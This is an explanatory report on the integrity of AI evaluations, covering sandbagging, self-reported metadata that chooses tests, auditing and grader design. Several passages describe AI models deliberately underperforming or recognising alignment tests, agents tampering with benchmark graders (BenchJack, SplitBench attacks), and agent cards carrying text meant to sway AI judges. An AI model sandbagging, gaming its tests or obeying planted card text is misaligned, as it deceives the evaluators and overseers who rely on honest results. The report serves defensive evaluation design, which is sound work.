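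Training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently performed at their full ability. This didn't show which models had been sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. But an evaluator assigning a tier can still use the higher score, because they only need to know what the model can do.

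To use this method, the evaluator needs a correct solution to demonstrate, which may not exist for the hardest tasks, and permission to retrain the model, which few outsiders get. Taylor and colleagues studied models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently.

Most of the models that Ahlqvist and colleagues studied in 2026 could easily recognise a test, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. A model that recognises a test could sandbag, deliberately underperforming on the test while working normally for customers, though being able to recognise tests doesn't mean that it does so.

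The Code of Practice requires evaluators to reduce the risk of sandbagging with state-of-the-art methods and suggests fine-tuning as one. Evaluation teams should also get, where appropriate, the model's reasoning, data on its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators get the same kinds of access, but not for a "similarly safe or safer" model, because the Code doesn't require them to test it. A model that successfully underperformed on the quick benchmarks could therefore avoid the deeper tests most likely to reveal its ability, and the provider's own staff would have to catch it.

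### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies and US President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it describes four layers of protection for frontier models:

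1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

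On 3 December, the companies set deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They will have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and may start it before the standards they are supposed to apply exist.

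An auditor could help check a company's tiers by asking how it classified each model and repeating some of the measurements. The accord doesn't clearly give auditors that job. Its third layer is about whether controls work, while the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has auditors "monitor model safety", which could mean much more. An auditor who looks only at models the company calls frontier might never examine a model like GPT-4.1. The contract therefore needs to guarantee the auditor a list of all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and the right to question their tiers.

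An auditor paid by the company it audits is also under pressure to agree with it, because an auditor that often disagrees may not get hired again. Having the auditor report to an independent board committee reduces this pressure, but only if management can't replace the auditor without the committee's approval.

The US government also tests some models directly. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration had kept the framework for the government's newer review process confidential, so outsiders couldn't check how that process selects models. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies urged the president to publish the framework.

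### Is it reasonable to let developers sort their own models?

Testing every model fully would take a lot of staff time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and every provider in the top tier must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At 20 days each, one evaluation per risk takes a team 80 business days. A company that released an update every month would need 960 team days a year, or four teams working full time, and many of those updates would change almost nothing. The same experts could learn more by spending longer on the few models that are really new.

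Regulators also have limited staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. A unit of that size could study a dozen models closely, but not hundreds.

Developers can also test a model long before its release. They know more than anyone else about what changed between two models, such as whether an update added new training data or only corrected a bug. A regulator that ignored this information would choose worse tests.

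A developer can share what it knows without making the final decision. Under the EU's compute rule, the provider reports the facts, and the Commission can overrule the provider's conclusion. Low-tier classifications need this check more than high-tier ones, because a developer that puts a model in too high a tier only gives itself extra work. A regulator could, for example, run the full safety tests on a few randomly chosen low-tier models.

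Cost is also a much better reason for skipping a test than for withholding its results. OpenAI had already run its standard safety evaluations on GPT-4.1, so a short report would have taken little extra work. It has since begun to share more results. In May 2025 it launched a public page for its safety results, and when it updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 that November, it published an addendum to the system card with baseline safety scores for the new versions.

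## How often does this happen, and has it been exploited?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many evaluation tools use facts reported by the tested side to choose the tests, their settings or the pass mark. Researchers have partly measured how often those facts are wrong. There is no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately misreporting them to pass an AI evaluation.

These rates can be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reported metadata determines which tests are run in 200 of 1,000 evaluations. The metadata is wrong in 20 of those 200, the error changes the verdict in four, and one of those four errors is a lie. The error rate is 10%, but only 0.4% of all verdicts are wrong for this reason and 0.1% are fraudulent, so quoting the 10% alone would make such wrong verdicts look 25 times as common as they are.

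The known error rates also depend on where researchers look. In the studies described earlier, 41 of 65 agent cards appeared to break a structural rule, 17 of 23 models gave a cutoff date that was too early when asked, and 11 of 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers had the fingerprint of a different model from the one they named. But another study matched 92 of 96 endpoints to the model they named. Averaging these figures would mean little, because they count different kinds of error and none of the samples represents evaluations in general.

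### How many tools let reported facts choose the tests?

The closest evidence on exposure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied 57 open-source harnesses, each with at least 500 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. They sorted the harnesses by what the software can do, not by who supplies the facts it uses, so their data can't show what share of them is exposed.

The data suggest which harnesses are more likely to be exposed. Of the 57 harnesses, 23 run fixed collections of tasks and 12 compute a single metric without calling a remote model. A declared capability has few ways to change the tests in these 35. The other 22 call models over the internet, so they depend more on what a service reports. Of these, 12 each test one ability, such as writing correct code, and 10 are platforms that can run many kinds of evaluation.

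The true exposure rate could be higher or lower than 39% (22 out of 57). A harness with fixed questions can still take its settings from the model's own files or drop questions according to a declared cutoff, and a broad platform may leave every choice to the evaluator.

Few of the harnesses in the study have features that could help expose a false report. Only four of the 57 can draw test inputs from real user traffic, so evaluators who use the others need separate evidence to check a developer's description of its customers. Only five can alert the evaluator when a score drops between runs, which can be a sign that a service has swapped the model behind an unchanged name. With the rest, someone has to compare the scores by hand.

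The sample is also limited to popular open-source software. It leaves out developers' safety policies and regulators' rules, where reliance on reported facts is easier to see. The EU's compute threshold, for example, depends on the developer's own records.

### What do evaluation reports disclose?

Readers could estimate the exposure rate themselves if evaluation reports explained where each setting came from, but most reports don't even give all the settings. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) examined 38 documents, including system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluators' reports, and checked what each disclosed about the first capability score it presented.

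Only 13% of the documents fully reported the elicitation budget, which is how much help and how many chances the model got. A full report had to identify the harness and its version, the compute or token limit, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined the attempts into a score. Another 79% gave some of this information. Only 8% properly explained how the model's training cutoff related to the test questions. Angulo and colleagues identified five ways that answers can reach a model, and no document covered all five.

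These percentages are rough. In the main part of the study, the two coders agreed on the code for the elicitation budget only 48% of the time before one of the researchers settled the disputes. They often disagreed about what counted as identifying a harness.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found even bigger gaps when it combined public results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other contributors. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Every record of an agent test lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

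Developers disclosed less than independent evaluators. The database had results from both for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the independent evaluators' records. The label identifying a record as the developer's or an independent evaluator's is self-reported.

Missing settings make false ones harder to find, though they are not themselves false. The lack of second measurements also makes false settings harder to find, since 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues made no allowance for chance, and the organisations may have used different settings, so these differences don't show that half of the groups contain an error.

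According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon, OpenAI and Google have all offered commercial services that test models and report the results, but none of them signs those results cryptographically. Customers therefore can't use a signature to check whether someone changed the model's name or the score after the test.

### How could researchers count exposed tools?

A direct count would need a broader sample than open-source harnesses. Researchers could list harnesses, protocol test kits, leaderboards, commercial services, and the written policies of developers and regulators, then draw a random sample from each list. For each tool or policy, they would:

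1. List every field that might change the tests, their settings or the pass mark.
2. Trace each field to its source, which could be the evaluator, the tested side, a third party or a default in the software.
3. Change the field's value, leave the system alone, and see whether the test plan changes. For a written policy, they would apply its rules to two otherwise identical descriptions.
4. Record whether anything checks the field before the verdict, and whether that check compares it with independent evidence or only looks at its format.

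A tool would count as exposed if the tested side supplies at least one field that changes the plan and that isn't checked against independent evidence. A random sample of 100 tools would usually be enough to estimate the share that are exposed to within about 10 percentage points. The researchers should also weight the tools by use, because a flaw in a regulator's procedure matters more than the same flaw in a program few people use.

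The third step is necessary because software doesn't always follow its settings. Zhao and colleagues describe a fault in COMET, a tool that scores machine translations. COMET accepted the value "sparsemax" for one setting, but two of its models ignored it and used a different calculation, "softmax", without giving an error. Someone who read only the configuration file would have recorded the wrong calculation.

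Two people should classify each field independently. When Zhao and colleagues did this for a sample of 377 reported software problems, the coders agreed 92% of the time on whether and where a problem affected an evaluation, but only 78% of the time on its cause. In Angulo and colleagues' study, the coders often disagreed about whether a question applied to a document at all. Changing a field and checking whether the test plan changes avoids some of these disputes, because the coders can observe the result instead of interpreting the wording.

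The same sample could help measure the error rate. For each exposed tool, researchers could take some completed evaluations, find the true value of the reported field, and repeat the evaluations where the reported value was wrong. This would show how often the field was wrong and how many of those errors changed a verdict.

Falsification is harder to count because it depends on what the person who filled in the metadata field knew. Even a surprising score is weak evidence of falsification. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test when run with one program and 0.070 with another, although nobody had lied about the model, because the two programs processed text differently.

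### Which false declarations are known?

A false declaration can help a system pass in at least five ways. The evidence for them varies:

| False declaration | Possible benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a capability | The evaluator skips its tests | Only possible: the A2A kit's rules allow it, but there is no confirmed case of someone doing it to pass |
| Giving too early a training cutoff | Leaked questions count as new | Wrong dates are documented, but deliberate misdating is only possible |
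| Naming another version | The system gets credit for another model's results | Mismatches are documented and researchers have shown that some substitutes pass identity tests, but there is no confirmed case of someone doing it to pass |
| Reporting an easier use or a lower tier | Fewer tests or a lower pass mark | Disputed classifications are documented, but a deliberately false one is only possible |
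| Putting persuasive text in the metadata | An AI evaluator gives a better verdict | Researchers have tested it in experiments, and one real card tried to influence AI agents choosing a service |

The mismatches in model names are the closest to documented falsification. A reseller that charges for one model and delivers a cheaper one has deceived its customers if it did so knowingly. But its aim would be to save money, and any effect on an evaluation would be incidental. The disputes over Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's classification of GPT-4.1 don't establish that either company reported something it knew to be false.

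An agent card contains free text, such as a description of the agent and its skills. An AI model may read this text when it decides which agent to use or whether a card is safe, so the card's author can include instructions or exaggerated claims to influence that decision. This kind of persuasive text doesn't need to misstate a capability or a date.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for such text on the public internet by checking 36.1 million domains, where they found 310 valid agent cards. Two people labelled each card independently, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent called Einstein and included the claim that it "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests about cryptocurrency. This claim was meant to win customers,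 not to pass a safety test. The labels covered only the text of the cards, so a card labelled harmless could still contain false claims.

One of the ten possible attacks on the researchers' list targets evaluators directly, by placing a request for a favourable verdict in the card for an automated checker to read. The researchers generated 260 hostile cards covering all ten attacks and asked nine AI models to judge them. The best judge caught 92.3% and the worst caught 25.8%, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. The figures don't show how well the request for a favourable verdict works by itself.

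A judge that catches more bad cards may also reject many good ones. On the 310 real cards, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 45.7% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 and flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones. Still, 14 of its 39 warnings were false alarms, because harmless cards are much more common.

Other researchers have tested attacks on AI agents that read cards to choose which other agents to work with. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report that one team showed, in a test setup, that altered cards can redirect an agent to an attacker's server. Another team built a benchmark that includes fake cards and "capability cloaking". An evaluator that lets a model read the same cards could have a similar weakness, but these experiments don't measure how often a false card would lead to an undeserved pass.

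### What do attacks on AI benchmarks show?

Researchers have much stronger evidence about a related problem, in which an AI agent tampers with its results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark. BenchJack maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for flaws, and then writes a program that gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

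BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it could cheat on fewer than 90% of the tasks. It found 219 separate flaws. One of the simplest attacks was on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software. The benchmark ran its tests in an environment that the agent's submission could modify, so a nine-line file could change the reported test results to passes.

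Fixing individual flaws often didn't help for long. After one round of repairs, almost all of BenchJack's original attacks failed, but it soon found new ones. The repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. Those four were better designed to begin with, for example with a clearer separation between the agent and the scoring software. Up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them.

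In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) present SplitBench, a framework that runs the agent's code in one environment and keeps the expected answers in another. The second environment checks the outputs, so code that takes over the first can't simply report a pass. The researchers converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two coding benchmarks to this design and had AI agents write attacks on each task's grading.

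The benchmarks' original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, or 54%. In one task, the agent had to repair a file with a security flaw, and the original grader passed an attack that just deleted the file. SplitBench accepted none of the 429 attacks. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers included a converted task only after it had rejected all the attacks written for it.

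A separate trial is a fairer test of SplitBench. An attacking agent that could read the grading code, but not the expected answers, completed 168 attempts. SplitBench rejected 126 and passed the other 42. None of the 42 passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself, and 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks. In one task, for example, the agent had to report the number of tokens in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. The agent passed by writing every number below ten million.

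Both studies concern trusted results rather than trusted metadata. If a system leaves out a capability and the evaluator skips the tests for it, SplitBench has no forged result to reject. Nor do the success rates of 54% and nine out of ten estimate how many evaluations a false declaration could compromise.

One of BenchJack's eight classes of flaw, "trusting untrusted output", covers any signal that the agent can influence, which includes a capability list that the agent writes about itself. Nine of ten well-known benchmarks failed almost completely when someone attacked their results, so it would be unwise to assume that the rules for choosing tests are sound just because nobody has attacked them.

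Cheating on results is also well documented outside such experiments. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the project's history. Models under test usually have less control over their selection metadata, because the developer writes it before the test starts. But an agent that can edit its own card or configuration could have the same incentive to do so as it has to tamper with its score.

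### Two precedents outside AI

Computer security has a close parallel in JSON Web Tokens, small pieces of data that websites use to confirm, for example, that a user has logged in. A signature protects the token against tampering, but the token's own header specifies how to check that signature. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020) explains that an attacker could change the method to "none", and some software would then accept the token without checking any signature.

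The remedy was to stop letting the token determine the signature method. Sheffer requires software libraries to let the receiving program list the methods it accepts, and to refuse any other. A draft revision, IETF's *JWT BCP* (2026), still lists the original flaw among known problems. An AI evaluator can apply the same principle by setting a minimum set of tests that must be run whatever the system declares. This is harder because an evaluator may not know what an AI system can do, whereas the signature methods a program accepts are known.

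Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for deliberate cheating. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The case covered about 590,000 US vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. According to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from signs such as steering wheel position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

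Volkswagen's cars faced the normal test, not an easier one obtained through a false declaration. The measurements correctly described how the cars behaved during the test. The deception was that customers got cars that behaved differently.

The official tests didn't expose Volkswagen's software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, whose independent analysis in 2014 raised questions about the cars' emissions in real use. After regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

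The lack of a confirmed case in AI is weak evidence that nobody has falsified metadata, especially when most published results come from a single party and leave out basic settings. Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests was not publicly known in 2013, although the cars had been on sale for years. The EPA announced on 25 September 2015, a week after its first violation notice, that it would add screening for such software to its compliance checks.

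## What should evaluators measure instead?

An evaluator doesn't need to know whether a developer is lying. It is enough to ensure that an unchecked statement from the tested side can't reduce the testing. The evaluator can do this in four steps:

1. List every field that can change the tests, their settings or the pass mark. The list should include values that software reads from the model's files without anyone asking for them.
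2. Name the person or program that controls each field.
3. Replace the field with a measurement wherever one exists.
4. If none exists, apply the strictest suite until the tested side shows that a lighter one is enough.

Evaluators need to identify the model first, because every other measurement applies only to the model tested. The table lists measurements that can replace the main metadata fields, based on the identity tests and cutoff estimates described earlier.

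| Field | Who usually controls it | What to use instead | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Developer or reseller | A hash of weights the evaluator holds, or a statistical identity test | Other requests may go to another model |
| Knowledge cutoff | Developer | Questions first published after the model's release, with an estimate from dated events as a check | The provider may have updated the model since |
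| Training datasets | Model's authors | Newly written examples of the same tasks | The new examples may be harder or easier |
| Optional protocol features | Agent's developer | A call to every feature, including undeclared ones | The agent may refuse only during the test |
| Skills and tools | Agent's developer | Tasks that need each ability, with logs the agent can't edit | Nobody can think of every skill to try |
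| Settings | Model files, serving software or developer | Values recorded from the running server | An untried setup may do better |
| Capability tier | Developer | A screening test given to every system | A low score may come from a poor setup or sandbagging |
| Users and safeguards | Developer | Randomly chosen real sessions and an ordinary customer account | Rare uses and later changes |

### What if a field can't be measured?

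An outsider can't work out a model's training compute from the finished model, and a product with no customers has no sessions to sample. In such cases, the evaluator should assign the system to the most demanding class it could plausibly belong to. If the pass mark is 70 for a small assistant and 90 for an autonomous agent, a system that could be either needs 90.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a similar rule. A type of device it has never classified automatically falls into class III, the strictest, whatever its actual risk. The maker can then apply for a lower class by showing that lighter controls are enough.

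OpenAI applied the same principle to its model Astra in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did well enough in early tests that the company couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Although OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra was at that level, it tightened security and paused whatever internal work with Astra didn't yet meet the new requirements.

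To qualify for a lighter suite, a developer has to show that the system lacks an ability, which is harder than showing that it has one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, suggests picking a task that anyone with the dangerous ability could do, then showing that the model fails at it even after a serious effort to get it to succeed. That effort should match what an attacker with the model's weights might try, including further training, better prompts and extra tools.

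The strict default needs one exception. A system shouldn't fail for lacking an optional feature such as streaming, so the evaluator can skip that feature's tests if the system refuses a call to it.

### A short test for every system

Running the strictest suite on every system is expensive, so evaluators can start by giving each one a short screening test. They can then use the score, rather than the developer's description, to choose which suite to run next.

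In METR's template, a model stays in the light category only if it scores below a set threshold on each of several simple benchmarks. Otherwise, it gets the full evaluation. The benchmarks cover general ability and the dangerous areas of weapons, hacking and AI research. METR advises setting the thresholds well below the scores of human experts and leading models, because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

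A screen can be very short if it adapts to the system. Adaptive tests use item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, give the one-parameter version:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The constant *a*, which is the same for every question, sets how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. If *a* is 1, a system has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability, 73% on one a unit easier and 12% on one two units harder.

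A question is most informative when the outcome is least certain. Its information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for a perfectly matched question and 0.105 for the one that is two units too hard. After each answer, the test updates its estimate of *θ* and picks the unused question with the most information. The standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, and the test stops when that error is small enough. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 perfectly matched questions.

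*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 38 models with a private bank of 2,815 medical questions. More than 40,000 medical students had already answered questions from the bank, and their answers were used to determine each question's difficulty. With a target standard error of 0.3, the adaptive test used an average of about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank. The study used a slightly fuller formula and an initial assumption about ability, which helps explain why it needed fewer than 45 questions.

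The correlation is less useful for assigning suites than it looks, because the 38 models ranged from half a billion to more than 120 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would rank such different models roughly correctly. An evaluator needs to know how often the screen puts a system on the wrong side of a particular boundary.

### How much margin does the boundary need?

Suppose systems with an ability above some boundary need the full suite. If the evaluator excused every system whose estimated ability fell below the boundary, a system exactly on it would be excused half the time. To cut this to about 5%, the evaluator has to excuse only systems whose estimates are at least 1.645 standard errors below the boundary. With a standard error of 0.3, that is a margin of 0.49.

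A longer screen allows a smaller margin, but halving the margin takes about four times as many questions. When *a* is 1 and the questions are well matched, the margin is 1 unit after 11 questions, 0.5 after 43 and 0.25 after 173. Evaluators should stop early for systems far from the boundary, set a maximum length for the rest, and send any system still in doubt to the full suite.

The margin should also allow for improvement before the next screen, since a developer may add tools or training in the meantime. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly applies safeguards before a model reaches the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

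*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that adaptive tests give each model a different path through the questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce, and that the chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark. An evaluator who only needs to sort systems around one boundary can avoid the problem of different paths by giving every system the same questions, with difficulties close to that boundary. These questions are less efficient for very weak and very strong systems, but those systems are easy to sort anyway.

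The larger obstacle is the question bank, because someone has to measure every question's difficulty first. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that such a bank may not exist for new or safety-critical tests. Balkır and colleagues estimate that this preparation yields a net saving only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset, so a programme that tests 100 systems would save little overall.

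### Why a low score isn't enough

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, models mathematically when tests keep AI agents from overstating their abilities. Agents do better to advertise honestly when the resources needed to fake competence on the tests outweigh the gain. Hard tests can create this condition because weak agents need a lot of resources to pass them. The argument doesn't apply to understated abilities, because a strong agent can fail a test on purpose without effort. A high screening score is therefore good evidence that an agent has an ability, while a low score is only weak evidence that it lacks one.

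Adaptive screening could make sandbagging easier. A system that gives a few wrong answers at the start lowers its estimated ability, gets easier questions, and may never face the hard ones. Giving every system some hard questions would help, since answering those correctly while failing easy ones would look suspicious.

An evaluator can also cause a low score by limiting computing power, as cheap screening tests almost always do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that tests with modest limits may now miss large gains in hacking ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends automated tests as a screening tool alongside regular human review, but considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

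General screens can also miss narrow specialists. A small model trained on biological sequences could score badly on one and still be dangerous, so METR's template excludes any model specially trained on chemical or biological data from the light category, whatever its scores.

Direct checks for sandbagging help, but their results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in a control condition. The good result may therefore not carry over to situations that look less like tests.

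A low score should therefore lower a system's priority for the full suite, but not exempt it. The evaluator should first look for other warning signs, such as specialist training, powerful tools or a failed identity test. The evaluator can then run the full suite on a random sample of the systems with none of these signs.

### What would this cost?

Suppose an evaluator has 100 systems. The full suite costs $50,000 per system, the screen costs $2,000, and the screen flags 30 systems.

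| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full suite for all | 100 × $50,000 | $5.0 million |
| Screen all, full suite for the 30 flagged | 100 × $2,000 + 30 × $50,000 | $1.7 million |
| The same, plus full audits of 10 of the other 70 | $1.7 million + 10 × $50,000 | $2.2 million |

The third plan costs less than half as much as the first. Checking individual fields adds little to the cost, since a statistical identity test often costs under $1 and a cutoff estimate can cost about $30.

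The price of the full suite is realistic for evaluations of AI agents. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. That is about $4,400 per model for one run, or about $36,000 per model for eight runs to see how reliable the agents are.

The screen may cost more than estimated, because the estimate assumes a test 25 times cheaper than the full suite. According to the same article, researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the ranking of models, but agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. If the screen has to be a shortened agent test, and its price is the full price divided by 3.5, it costs about $14,300 per system and the third plan costs $3.4 million. If the test costs half the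 full price, the plan costs $4.5 million and most of the saving is gone.

Ten random audits find only some of the misclassified systems. If one of the 70 is misclassified and an audit detects this 70% of the time, the chance of catching it is 1/7 × 0.7, or 10%. Repeating the audits raises that chance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability of catching a continuing problem within *c* rounds as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*c*, where *p* is the probability that each round independently catches it. At 10% per round, the chance is 27% after three rounds and 52% after seven.

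Even if audits never missed an error and found all ten systems correctly classified, as many as 16 of the 70 could still be misclassified, at the usual 95% confidence level. Random audits are useful mainly because they give developers a reason not to lie.

### How many audits are needed to deter lying?

Suppose a developer gains *G* by misreporting. The evaluator audits the system with probability *q*, an audit exposes the false report with probability *d*, and the developer then pays a penalty *L*. The expected penalty is *q* × *d* × *L*, so lying doesn't pay on average when

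*q* × *d* × *L* ≥ *G*.

If the gain is $2 million, the penalty $20 million and the detection power 0.7, then *q* must be at least 2 / (0.7 × 20), or one in seven. That minimum is 10 of the 70 unflagged systems. At that rate lying and honesty pay equally well, so a cautious evaluator would audit a few more.

The required rate is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Audit rate needed | Audits among 70 systems | Cost of audits |
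|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 14% | 10 | $0.5 million |
| Detection power of 0.35 | 29% | 20 | $1.0 million |
| Penalty of $5 million | 57% | 40 | $2.0 million |
| Gain of $10 million | 71% | 50 | $2.5 million |

If the penalty were only $2.5 million, auditing every system wouldn't be enough, because the expected penalty would be $1.75 million, less than the $2 million gain. An evaluator can also take back the gain, as in a model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026). The condition then becomes *q* × *d* × (*G* + *L*) ≥ *G*, which lowers the required audit rate from 14% to 13%.

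*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a more general problem in which people misreport their type to get a benefit, such as a welfare payment, and the auditor sets a separate audit rate for each reported type. The rates should be higher for reports more profitable to fake. For AI evaluations, this means concentrating audits on low-tier declarations, since a developer gains nothing by claiming a tier that brings more tests. Under the paper's assumptions, an auditor who fixes the rates in advance does as well as one who adjusts them after seeing the reports.

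Setting fixed audit rates also prevents a problem that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties". If auditors choose how often to inspect, a larger penalty leads them to inspect less because they expect fewer violations. A contract or law that sets a minimum number of audits removes that choice.

Regulators already use rates of this size. Carmakers supply the fuel economy figures for new cars in the United States, and the EPA confirms about 15% of the test results. This is close to one in seven only by coincidence, because the right rate depends on the gains and penalties in each industry.

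The condition works only for a developer that knows the report is false, knows the odds of being caught, cares about average profit and can pay the penalty. A startup with $5 million can lose at most $5 million, even if the fine is $20 million. A developer that enters last year's cutoff date by mistake never weighed the fine against the profit, although an audit can still find the error. A fine on the developer also doesn't deter a model that sandbags without the developer's knowledge.

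The formula also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a misclassified model helps someone build a weapon, even a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable on average won't undo the damage. Where harm could be severe and irreversible, the evaluator should run the full tests before release instead of relying on deterrence.

### Keeping declarations out of the selection

Random audits deal with false reports after the evaluator has relied on them. A better design keeps the tested side's reports from reducing the tests in the first place. Computer security has a principle for this called privilege separation, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. SplitBench, the framework by Houlamy and colleagues, applies it to grading in four steps:

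1. The agent works in its own environment, which doesn't contain the expected answers.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh environment.
3. A trusted program called the Oracle, which holds the expected answers, sends only the test's inputs to this second environment. A small program there, the adapter, runs the agent's work on them and returns the outputs.
4. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the verdict.

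In one task, the agent must extend a scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The second environment receives the expression but never the answer. A forged report that every test passed has no effect, because the Oracle only compares values. SplitBench also labels the returned output with the test it belongs to, rather than relying on the output for that label, because SplitBench started the environment itself.

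AI agents converted 180 benchmark tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. They couldn't convert another 22, mostly because those tasks needed something the design doesn't support, such as a server that keeps running or a speed target. The separation changed few honest verdicts. In 1,374 comparisons on the same files, SplitBench and the original graders agreed 98.7% of the time. Of the 18 disagreements, five were errors by the original grader, and 12 arose because the agent had changed or added test files.

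In 87 of the converted tasks, SplitBench still relies on reports from the benchmark's own software about whether old features work, and an agent could forge these reports. The agent can't pass a task just by forging them, because the Oracle checks the new feature separately.

An evaluator can separate the selection of tests in the same way. One component measures the system. Another stores the developer's declarations, with their dates, as claims. A third, which the tested side can't change, chooses the tests by a simple rule:

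- The suite contains every test that either the measurements or the declarations call for.
- The pass mark is the higher of the two that they imply.

Under this rule, a declaration can add tests or raise the pass mark, but it can't remove tests or lower the pass mark. If a developer leaves out an ability that the measurements find, the tests stay the same. If the developer declares an ability that the measurements missed, the evaluator tests that too, so the developer's knowledge is still useful. If a field is missing or unreadable, the evaluator applies the strict default.

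Each ability needs its own pass mark. With a single overall percentage, a developer could declare extra abilities the system is good at and use those passes to make up for failures elsewhere.

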